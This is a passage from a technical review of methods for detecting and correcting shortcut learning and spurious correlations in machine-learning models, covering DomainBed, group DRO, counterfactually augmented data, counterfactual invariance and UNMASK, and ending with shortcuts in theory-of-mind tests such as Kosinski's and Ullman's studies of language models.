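The penalised model depends on colour more than the ordinary one does because the penalty tests only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same factor would reduce the error. In the first environment, the ideal confidence is 0.946 when shape and colour agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The penalised model is slightly too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second. Shrinking its outputs would reduce the error in the first case but increase it in the second, and the two effects cancel exactly. They also cancel in the second environment, so the penalty is zero. Adjusting the two outputs separately would reduce the error, so this solution fails the original condition.

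Adding more environments does not help if colour disagrees with the label in fewer than 28% of the images in each one. Increasing the penalty's weight makes the result worse, because it moves the model from the ordinary solution towards the one in the last column.

The harm in this example is limited to the models' confidence. All three models follow shape when shape and colour disagree, so they give identical answers and are right 90% of the time in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on such images, training with the penalty gave about the same test loss as ordinary training. On the original coloured digits, the penalty clearly did better.

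Even that success depended on how the experimenters chose settings such as the weight of the penalty. Kamath and colleagues report that the 2019 experimenters chose them partly by accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath's team instead picked the network that best met the training objective, its test loss was notably worse than that of a model that always outputs zero.

### DomainBed

Someone who needs a model for an unfamiliar environment has no test data for choosing the model's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete without a way to choose them. They built DomainBed, a collection of image data sets and training programs, to compare methods fairly.

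In the 2021 version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven data sets. Two contain handwritten digits, coloured or rotated, and the other five contain pictures from several sources or in several styles. They held out each environment in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and ran all the experiments three times, training 58,000 models in all.

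They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways: by accuracy on unused examples from the training environments, on a training environment left out for the purpose, or on data from the test environment. They included the last only for reference, since it uses information a real user would not have. The table gives test accuracy in percent for some of the methods. CORAL makes the averages and correlations of a model's features alike across environments.

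| | Unused training examples | Left-out training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Average of seven data sets* | | | |
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| *Coloured digits only* | | | |
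| Ordinary training | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 52.0 | 40.3 | 67.7 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. CORAL was an exception in their own results, leading by 1.8 points when they chose settings on a left-out environment, but they found no statistically significant improvement. A larger network raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points, more than any of the 13 methods did. Invariant risk minimisation trails ordinary training in the first column mostly because of one data set, DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% against 40.9%. On the other six, the two were almost level.

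### Whether the data sets contain the right changes

In their 2020 version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that only the coloured digits clearly contain the kind of change that invariant risk minimisation addresses. In the other data sets, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to their labels, since a dog is still a dog whether it is drawn or photographed. A method can therefore do poorly at recognising drawings without the causal theory being wrong, because the theory concerns a different problem.

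Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question the data. They ask why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons, and suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, contrasts DomainBed's realistic data with toy problems such as the coloured digits, on which most of the specialised methods do beat ordinary training.

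This reply explains the results on the other six data sets better than those on the coloured digits, which do contain the right kind of change. On the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation gained ten points when the experimenters chose its settings using the test environment, but only half a point when they used held-out training examples. The method could therefore find a better solution, but the experimenters could identify it only by using the test environment, which a fair test rules out. The misleading colour still helps on the held-out training examples, so choosing settings by them favours models that rely on colour.

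### Five methods without a causal graph

Other methods try to reduce reliance on a cue without a causal graph. Each needs some different knowledge instead.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups by answer and cue. The thousand stories with the word "secretly" form four groups, of 475, 25, 25 and 475. A model that answers by the word is wrong on every story in the two small groups. Group DRO minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error:

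minimise max_g R_g over the model's parameters,

where R_g is the average error in group g. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's error is high. A large network can defeat this by memorising the 50 exceptions, so the developers of group DRO combined it with strong limits on the size of the network's parameters and stopped training early. DomainBed used whole environments as the groups, so its results say little about how well group DRO works when researchers have labelled the cue.

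Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds a second network that learns to identify the environment from the model's features. The model learns to predict the answer while making the second network fail. This removes features that are more common in one environment than in another, but a spurious cue can be equally common in both. In the earlier example, "secretly" matches the character's absence in 95% of one collection and 80% of the other, yet it appears in exactly half the stories in each. The word does not help to identify the collection, so the training does not push the model to remove it. A variant that compares only examples with the same answer would detect the difference between 95% and 80%.

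Learning from Failure, developed by Nam and colleagues in 2020, trains two models together. The first concentrates on examples it already finds easy, which strengthens any shortcut it has picked up. The second gives each example the weight

W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two models' errors on it. Suppose the second model is still guessing, with a probability of 0.5 for every right answer. If the first gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 in typical stories and 0.1 in exceptions, the usual logarithmic error gives weights of about 0.07 and 0.77. The 50 exceptions then make up 37% of the total weight instead of 5%. But the first model also fails on stories that are merely difficult or have the wrong label, and the method gives those extra weight too.

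ReBias, published by Bahng and colleagues in 2020, uses a model that is deliberately too limited to learn much except the cue. For images, this can be a network that processes only small patches and so must rely on texture. The main model learns the task with a penalty for statistical dependence between its features and the limited model's. For the stories, a limited model might receive the words without their order. But such a model could also learn something from "left the room", which bears on the right answer.

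Deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains only the last layer of a network that has already undergone ordinary training. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned to represent the genuine cause and that the last layer gives the spurious cue too much weight. Researchers retrain the last layer on a small set with equally many examples from each group, preferably examples that the network was not trained on. In the original experiments, a set a quarter of the size of the training data was enough to match group DRO.

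| Method | What researchers must know about the cue |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | Its value in every training and validation example |
| Domain-adversarial training | Nothing directly, but they must know each example's environment |
| Learning from Failure | That a model learns it more easily than the genuine cause |
| ReBias | What kind of cue it is, so that they can build a model limited to it |
| Retraining the last layer | Its value in enough examples to make a balanced set |

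None of this knowledge makes up for missing examples. If "secretly" appears in every story with an absent character and in no others, two of the four groups are empty, so neither group DRO nor last-layer retraining can correct the model, and Learning from Failure has no exceptions to emphasise. ReBias can still penalise a model for resembling one that uses the word, but it would also penalise a model that gave every right answer, because that model would show the same resemblance.

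### Recommendations for theory of mind

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) covers 58 papers on theory of mind in machines and names shortcuts as one of the main problems in interpreting the results. It recommends group DRO, domain-adversarial training, Learning from Failure and ReBias as remedies, but its discussion of shortcuts cites no test of any of them on a theory-of-mind task. The recommendation is based on the methods' results on other tasks, which in the comparisons above are image tasks.

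The four remedies would also be difficult to apply, because they change how a model learns, and most of the work in the review tests finished models. Of the 49 papers with experiments on language models, 42 used GPT models, and outside researchers cannot change the training objective of most of these. Some researchers did train models on theory-of-mind tasks, but Sarıtaş and colleagues warn that the test questions were mostly very similar to the training questions. A shortcut learned in training would then also work on the test, so a good score after applying a remedy would not show that the remedy had removed the shortcut.

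### Correction methods compared in 2026

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods under harsh conditions. It used nine data sets, one of ovarian follicles and two versions each of four other kinds of image, including faces and tissue samples. Eight of the data sets had only 800 training images, and the smallest groups had eight images each. One uncorrected model was right on 97.5% of its validation images, which contained the same cue as the training images, but on only 51.1% of a test set with groups of equal size.

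The researchers tested group DRO and last-layer retraining against three methods that start from an explanation of which features the model uses. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC locate the cue in the model's internal activations, then remove it or penalise the model for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has also changed. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The researchers supplied correct cue labels to every method except CFKD, which does not use them. The figures below are averages over the nine data sets, calculated from the published results.

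| | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Retraining the last layer | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the best average accuracy on six of the nine data sets, but its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. This was an important advantage, because the other methods received cue labels but had no independent source of correct answers for new images. Bender was also lead author on the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD.

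The design also put the two older methods, group DRO and last-layer retraining, at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, although researchers normally use it from the start. They retrained last layers on images the model had already seen, usually just 32. In most cases the model already classified all of these correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicle images, where each group supplied 93 examples, last-layer retraining reached 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. On one version of the tissue images it was the best method, with 81.8%, while CFKD did not improve on the uncorrected model's 75.4%.

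Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the cue labels automatically, by grouping images according to which parts had influenced the model. The labels were too poor to use for four of the nine data sets, and in one small group only 20% of them were correct. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because the validation data for most data sets contained only two images from each of the smallest groups. The study did not test invariant risk minimisation, domain-adversarial training, Learning from Failure or ReBias, so it does not show how well three of the four remedies recommended for theory of mind would have worked.

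## Rewriting examples to change only the cue, since 2019

When a cue and a cause always occur together in the data, people can edit existing examples to create the missing ones, where the two occur separately. For example, an editor can delete "secretly" from a story without changing the plot, or mention the box before the basket. Such an edit is an intervention that changes one chosen feature and keeps the rest, and the edited copy is called a counterfactual example.

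An editor can change either the cue or the cause. Editing the cue, for example by deleting "secretly", tests whether the model relies on it. Bringing Sally back into the room edits the cause and changes the right answer, so if the output stays the same, the model is not using what she saw.

| | Original: Sally is out, story contains "secretly" | Cue edit: "secretly" deleted | Cause edit: Sally watches |
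|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Basket | Basket | Box |
| Model that follows the word | Basket | Box | Basket |
| Model that always names the basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Model that follows what Sally saw | Basket | Basket | Box |

A test made only of cue edits would pass the model that always names the basket.

Edited copies can also serve as training data. Suppose someone copies each of the thousand stories, switches whether the character is absent or watching, and changes nothing else. The 475 stories with "secretly" and an absent character yield 475 with "secretly" and a watching one, and the 25 with "secretly" and a watching character yield 25 with an absent one. Together, the originals and copies include 1,000 stories with the word, 500 for each answer, so the word no longer predicts the answer. The same would happen if the word and the absence had agreed in every original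 story. The editor doesn't have to know that "secretly" is a cue, since any feature the edits leave unchanged ends up equally often with each answer. Copies in which only the word changes would also balance the word, but no other cue.

### What else an edit changes

Changing one feature of a text often requires changing more than one word. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), a language model changes a person's apparent gender by rewriting pronouns, gendered nouns, titles and first names, including names inside e-mail addresses. If another model answers the rewritten text differently, it may be responding to the gender or just to the new wording.

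In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers, but paraphrasing the questions changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The 14.9% alone is therefore not evidence of gender bias. Testing whether a model relies on a cue requires a control group of paraphrases that keep the cue, and only the excess over that group's rate of changed answers is evidence of reliance.

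### Film reviews rewritten by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired online workers to make cause edits to 2,500 IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative, so that each verdict was reversed. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One changed a sports film's "worst" scene to its "wildest" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Another changed the description of a hidden world from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

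Two workers revised each review. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept one per review. They used 1,707 of the resulting pairs for training, 488 for testing, and the rest for choosing settings. The table gives accuracy in percent for a linear model based on word frequencies and for BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training data | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, rewritten reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, rewritten reviews |
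|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The last two rows compare equal amounts of data. Replacing half the original reviews with rewritten ones lowered scores on original reviews by less than two points and raised scores on rewritten ones by 33 points for the linear model and 9 points for BERT. In the linear model, "horror" had counted toward a negative review and "romantic" toward a positive one. Workers who made a negative horror review positive left the word "horror" in place, so it stopped predicting the verdict, although nobody had told them that genre was a problem.

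Some of the gain probably comes from the models learning how these workers write. The workers produced the rewritten test reviews as well as the training ones, and BERT could learn to tell rewritten reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy. Reviews and posts from other sources are a better test. BERT trained on the mixed set beat BERT trained on 3,400 originals by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three sources, training on the mixed set gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

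Kaushik and colleagues also rewrote sentence pairs from SNLI. A model given only the second sentences had reached 69% accuracy on the original data, about twice the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the rewritten data, the same second sentence appears with different first sentences and different answers, so it is much less useful on its own. Such a model scored 60.2% on ordinary pairs after training on 8,300 originals, but 44.0% after training on a set of the same size that was mostly rewritten.

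### When edited data do not help

Results on sentence pairs from other sources were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), found that training on the edited pairs helped no more than training on a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust on pairs designed to be difficult.

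Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to the words that editors leave unchanged. In one example, the first sentence describes a lady beside her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second says that the two children are "eating something", and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make it false. The word "two" appears once with each answer, as a spurious cue would, but it is a genuine cause because changing it to "three" would also have made the sentence false. A model trained on such pairs learns to compare the verbs and ignore the numbers.

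They proved a version of this for a linear model. The model learns to ignore the cues if the edits change all the genuine causes, but if the edits change too small a part of them, it can end up further from the ideal rule than it would with no edited data.

To test whether this happens in practice, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but pretrained on more text. Each training set had 1,400 pairs, either all ordinary pairs or half originals and half edits of a single type. Accuracy is in percent.

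| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: numbers changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one kind of edit helped on tests of that kind and hurt on the others. With the total number of examples fixed, mixing in more kinds of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of writing. Adding more edited data worked less well. It was better than ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples, which suggests that the workers kept making the same few kinds of change.

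Inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, so the edits also strengthened the link between negation and contradiction that already existed in the original data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

Film reviews may have fared better because a review expresses its opinion in many places, so reversing it takes many edits, whereas changing a single word can reverse the answer to a sentence pair. Later researchers used language models to vary the edits or aim them at known cues. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed looser rewriting of whole reviews, and its data outperformed the human edits in some settings. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*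 (Jaimes, 2025) starts from the two-word phrases most closely tied to one answer and has a language model rewrite the first sentence of a pair so that each phrase also appears with a conflicting answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) extends the approach to reward models, which score language models' answers.

### Counterfactual invariance

Some features are hard to edit. Nobody has a simple procedure for turning an enthusiastic text into a gloomy one with everything else the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, asked what researchers can do without edited copies. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

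f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

with exceptions of probability zero at most. In other words, the model would pass every possible cue edit.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so researchers can't check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues derived a condition that every invariant model must satisfy and that researchers can check in ordinary data if Z is recorded. The condition depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

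**The text causes the label.** Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. The model predicts the votes (Y), and its predictions should not depend on the review's sentiment (Z). In this invented example, people who buy books write more positive reviews than people who buy clothes and also vote more generously, so product type confounds sentiment and votes. Detailed reviews earn more votes, and sentiment affects neither the detail nor the votes.

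| | Reviews | Voted helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, detailed | 100 | 84 |
| Positive, brief | 100 | 50 |
| Negative, detailed | 100 | 66 |
| Negative, brief | 100 | 20 |

A model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review is invariant to sentiment. It makes this prediction for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, so its output is statistically independent of sentiment:

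f(X) ⟂ Z.

Among reviews that people voted helpful, however, the model predicts "helpful" for 84 of 134 positive ones (63%) and 66 of 86 negative ones (77%). Both detail and product type affect the vote, which makes it a collider, so looking only at reviews with the same vote creates a link between detail and sentiment. Requiring equal rates among reviews with the same vote would wrongly penalise the model.

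**The label causes the text.** A critic decides on a rating (Y) and then writes a review to explain it. The model predicts the rating from the review, and the film's genre (Z) should not affect the prediction. Suppose comedies get high ratings more often than horror films. Suppose also that, in every genre, critics use words of praise in 90% of reviews with a high rating and 10% of those with a low one.

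| | Reviews | Containing praise |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy, high rating | 80 | 72 |
| Comedy, low rating | 20 | 2 |
| Horror, high rating | 20 | 18 |
| Horror, low rating | 80 | 8 |

A model that follows the praise is invariant to genre, yet it predicts a high rating for 74% of comedies and 26% of horror films. Here the independence holds only among reviews with the same rating, where the rates are 90% for both genres or 10% for both:

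f(X) ⟂ Z | Y.

The thousand false-belief stories follow this pattern if the writers choose the plot, which determines the answer, before they choose the words. A perfect model, which tracks the character's absence, names the old hiding place in 95% of stories with "secretly" and 5% of those without it. Forcing these rates to be equal would make the model give wrong answers. Among stories with the same right answer, its output doesn't vary with the presence of "secretly".

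The condition within each label also applies when the text causes the label but the link between Z and Y comes from selection instead of a confounder, as long as that link is purely spurious.

To use these results in training, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual error. The penalty measures how much the distribution of the model's outputs differs between values of Z, either overall or within each label. Unlike the methods that compare environments, this method needs data from only one environment, but the researcher must know the direction of causation.

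The researchers tested the penalty with BERT on Amazon clothing reviews, after attaching one of two meaningless endings to very common words such as "the". The ending was correlated with the star rating, and the rating causes the text. With the penalty that matches this causal structure, swapping the endings changed as few as 1.4% of predictions, with little loss of accuracy. With the mismatched penalty, at least 2.8% of predictions changed, and accuracy fell greatly. In another test where the label causes the text, the model judged whether a product was tagged as clothing, and the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than no penalty did. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the strength of the spurious correlation changed between training and test.

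### Why independence does not prove invariance

Every invariant model satisfies the appropriate condition, but so do many models that are not invariant, because the condition concerns the overall rates of each output rather than what happens to each example. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a small case with two coin flips. In terms of the stories, suppose a model names the old hiding place when a story either contains "secretly" or has an even number of letters, but not both. Suppose also that, for each right answer, half the stories with the word and half of those without it have an even number of letters. The model then names the old place in half the stories with the word and half of those without it, so its output is independent of the word. Yet adding or removing the word without changing whether the letter count is even would change the model's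 answer to every story.

This is an extreme case. How often Z can change the output depends on how lopsided the outputs are. If a model with two possible answers gives one of them with probability p whatever the value of Z, the formulas of Fawkes and Evans imply that the share of examples on which Z makes no difference can be anywhere from |1 − 2p| to 1. At p = 0.5, that share could be anything from 0 to 1. At p = 0.9, Z can make a difference to at most 20% of examples. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of independence conditions alone limits how often Z changes the output.

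They also showed that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it uses nothing that Z affects. If Z is an adverb, the function can still use nearly the whole story. But if Z is a feature such as the writer's mood, which may influence every sentence, the only invariant function could be one that gives the same answer for every story.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap and consider it unavoidable with unedited data. In their experiments the penalty reduced the number of changed predictions, but they showed this by editing the reviews.

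### UNMASK

Researchers must suspect a cue before they can edit it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for cues and the test of whether a model relies on them. First, the language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short line of code that returns true or false for any text. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the program runs each pattern on 5,000 examples and keeps those whose link to a label is statistically significant and also appears in a separate part of the data. On MNLI, this reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten.

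So far this shows only that the patterns predict labels in the data. To find out whether a classifier relies on one, UNMASK first checks that the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model judges whether the answer is still the same. The measure of reliance is the average of

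Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

BERT passed this threshold for nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa for six. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the pattern is associated with the label in the data, and a value of 1 means no association. The changes in probability are for BERT.

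| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
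| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

The last row is weak evidence that a model can ignore the strongest correlation in its training data. The test had only 27 edited pairs for that pattern, and the average fall was about as large as for negation, which had 421. Ravuru and Srivastava admit that the test had little power for this pattern. The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence that two models can learn different cues from the same data, since both were given the same edited pairs.

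A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the right answer. When several patterns occur in one example, the program removes them together, so the figure for each is an upper limit on its own effect. Yang and colleagues call for comparing each edited text with a paraphrase that keeps the pattern, but UNMASK compares it with the original, so some of the fall could come from the rewording. On two collections of film reviews, however, rewording to remove words such as "stupid" while preserving the reviewer's opinion changed the probability by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested met the criteria for reliance.

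The same lines of code can sort training examples into groups for the correction methods that need cue labels. One such method trains a small second model on the cues alone, so that the main model is less likely to learn them. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading guide to the answer. Retraining only the last layer did not help on HANS, but it was the best method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of religion, race or sexuality are correlated with abuse. It raised BERT's accuracy in the worst group there from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with group labels supplied by people.

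The test for reliance contributed little to that improvement. Last-layer retraining with all ten patterns that passed the statistical filter reached 70.7%. Dropping the one pattern that failed a stricter version of the test added 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The search mattered more, because retraining with groups based on single words that passed the same filter reached 68.2%.

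UNMASK can find only patterns that can be written in a line of code, such as "the basket comes before the box." It would miss a difference in topic or style between stories with true beliefs and stories with false ones.

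## Shortcuts in theory-of-mind tests, 2018 to 2023

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first false-belief tests for machines, using stories that a program wrote from templates. It kept the wording simple and uniform so that a model's score would depend on its reasoning and not on its command of English. But template programs easily produce patterns like "the basket comes before the box", and the uniform wording gave models ways to reach the answers without that reasoning.

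### Stories from templates

Each story is about Anne, Sally and an object such as a carton of milk. In the true-belief version, both are in the kitchen when Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry. In the false-belief version, Sally leaves before the move. In the second-order version, Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk and leaves too, and Sally comes back. In these stories, anyone who enters a room can see where everything is, so Sally now knows where the milk is, but Anne doesn't know that Sally knows.

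| Question | True belief (4 sentences) | False belief (5 sentences) | Second-order false belief (7 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Where will Sally look for it? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

The sentence counts come from the paper's sample stories. In those samples, a model could answer every question from the story's length, without following anyone's movements.

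Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four kinds of small neural network on such stories. When each story stood alone, the best network of each kind answered every question correctly. On a harder set that ran several stories together, none reached the 95% accuracy the researchers required. They then inserted unrelated sentences into the test stories, with a 10% chance of one appearing before each original sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

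| Network | Single stories | With random sentences | Joined stories | With random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 100 | 90.3 | 82.4 | 77.0 |
| Multiple observer model | 100 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 87.4 |
| Recurrent entity network | 100 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 |
| Relation network | 100 | 87.8 | 94.3 | 76.8 |

The random sentences don't change any of the correct answers, so the drop in scores shows that the networks relied on something the sentences disturb, perhaps length or position. Nematzadeh and colleagues conclude that none of the networks could use the meaning of the sentences, but scores of 77% to 96% are not enough to establish that. The networks' training data also contained no such sentences, and unfamiliar input can lower scores for reasons unrelated to beliefs. The multiple observer model's score fell the least. It keeps a separate memory for each character of only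 the events that character witnessed, so its designers had built the genuine cause into it.

Le and colleagues argued in 2019 that such formulaic stories are a poor test, especially for models trained on them. Their replacement, ToMi, adds distracting sentences and changes the order of events. In one ToMi story, Jackson leaves the hall and enters the dining room before Chloe moves his boots. The dining room doesn't affect any answer, but it makes the story one sentence longer than the older false-belief template. ToMi's stories still came from templates, and in 2023 Sclar and colleagues reported that it had similar weaknesses.

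### Agents that learn from rewards

Much of the other early work used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) reviews these experiments and lists simpler rules that would have earned the same rewards.

| Task | What success seemed to show | A rule that might also work |
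|---|---|---|
| Take food only when a dominant agent cannot see it | Taking the other agent's perspective | Combine both agents' positions and orientations with the position of the food |
| Watch a simulated false-belief test and predict where the characters will go | Telling the characters' internal states apart | Use positions and distances |
| Cooperate or defect in a repeated game | Predicting the other player's policy | Copy the other player's last move |
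| Spread out with two partners to cover three landmarks | Working out which landmark each partner intends to cover | Use the starting arrangement |
| Give hints in the card game Hanabi | Forming beliefs about other players' beliefs | Use statistical regularities in the game |

They did not show that any agent had used these rules, and they say so under their table. Three of the four had worked on the food experiment themselves, so the criticism did not come from a rival group.

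The simpler rule in that experiment uses no spurious cue. The dominant agent's orientation is a genuine cause, because turning the agent round changes whether taking the food is the right choice. Aru and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly, for any rule simpler than the one the researchers had in mind. The simpler rule and the intended one lead to different choices only when the setting changes. If a wall stood between the dominant agent and the food, an agent that worked out what the dominant agent could see would take the food, while one that used only positions and orientations would leave it.

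Agents trained on narrow tasks are prone to learning shortcut rules because the reward is the only pressure on them. No known task requires theory of mind and nothing else, so researchers choose tasks that seem to require it, and the agent may find another way to solve them. Children learn theory of mind outside the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use to check for it afterwards. Even then, a pass is disputable evidence of theory of mind. Aru and colleagues point to long arguments over whether chimpanzees and infants pass such tests by using simple cues, and to evidence that adults fall back on rules of thumb when they are busy with something else.

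Aru and colleagues therefore recommend training agents in open-ended environments, where they meet many tasks and have to cooperate and compete. Their main example is XLand, a large simulated world whose agents learned complex strategies, though nobody knew whether they had learned theory of mind. A rule that depends on one fixed layout would earn less reward in such a world. But a varied world can have its own regularities, and Aru and colleagues say harder tasks alone will not solve the problem, since even Hanabi has patterns to exploit. They also doubt that theory of mind would simply appear in a rich enough environment. Human infants start with helpful biases, such as attention to faces, and seem to need language for the later steps.

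A test score can't show whether an agent is reasoning about other minds or using a shortcut, so some researchers recommend looking inside the network. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations, can test whether they carry information such as what another agent sees. Researchers can then remove the part of the activations that carries this information. If the agent still solves the task, it was probably using a shortcut, or else it didn't need that part.

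The review cites two works that come close to causal remedies, both as ways of teaching through explanations, but no method based on a causal graph. Lampinen and colleagues (2021) trained agents to explain their behaviour in ordinary language as an extra task, using synthetic explanations. This pushed the agents towards features that generalise better and, in some cases, helped them identify causal structure in their world. Akula and colleagues (2022) built CX-ToM, an image classifier that explains its decisions to a person step by step to increase the person's trust. Aru and colleagues suggest that explanations might also help agents acquire parts of theory of mind, but neither work is evidence that explanations remove a shortcut from a false-belief test.

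### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

Large language models made shortcuts a more pressing concern because they could answer questions about psychologists' own test stories without special training. The models in this dispute are long out of date, and their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the tests.

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 false-belief tasks to several models. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them, and the second, from January 2022, solved 70%. The davinci-003 version, from November 2022, solved 90%, and GPT-4 later solved 95%. Half the tasks used the Sally-Anne plot. The others used a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". In that example, a character named Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it,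 reads the label. The model then completes a sentence about what she believes the bag contains.

Within weeks, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two of the 40 stories in four ways each. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table shows how davinci-003 completed sentences about what a character believes or thinks.

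| Change to the story | Right answer | Model's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it is popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate | 87% |
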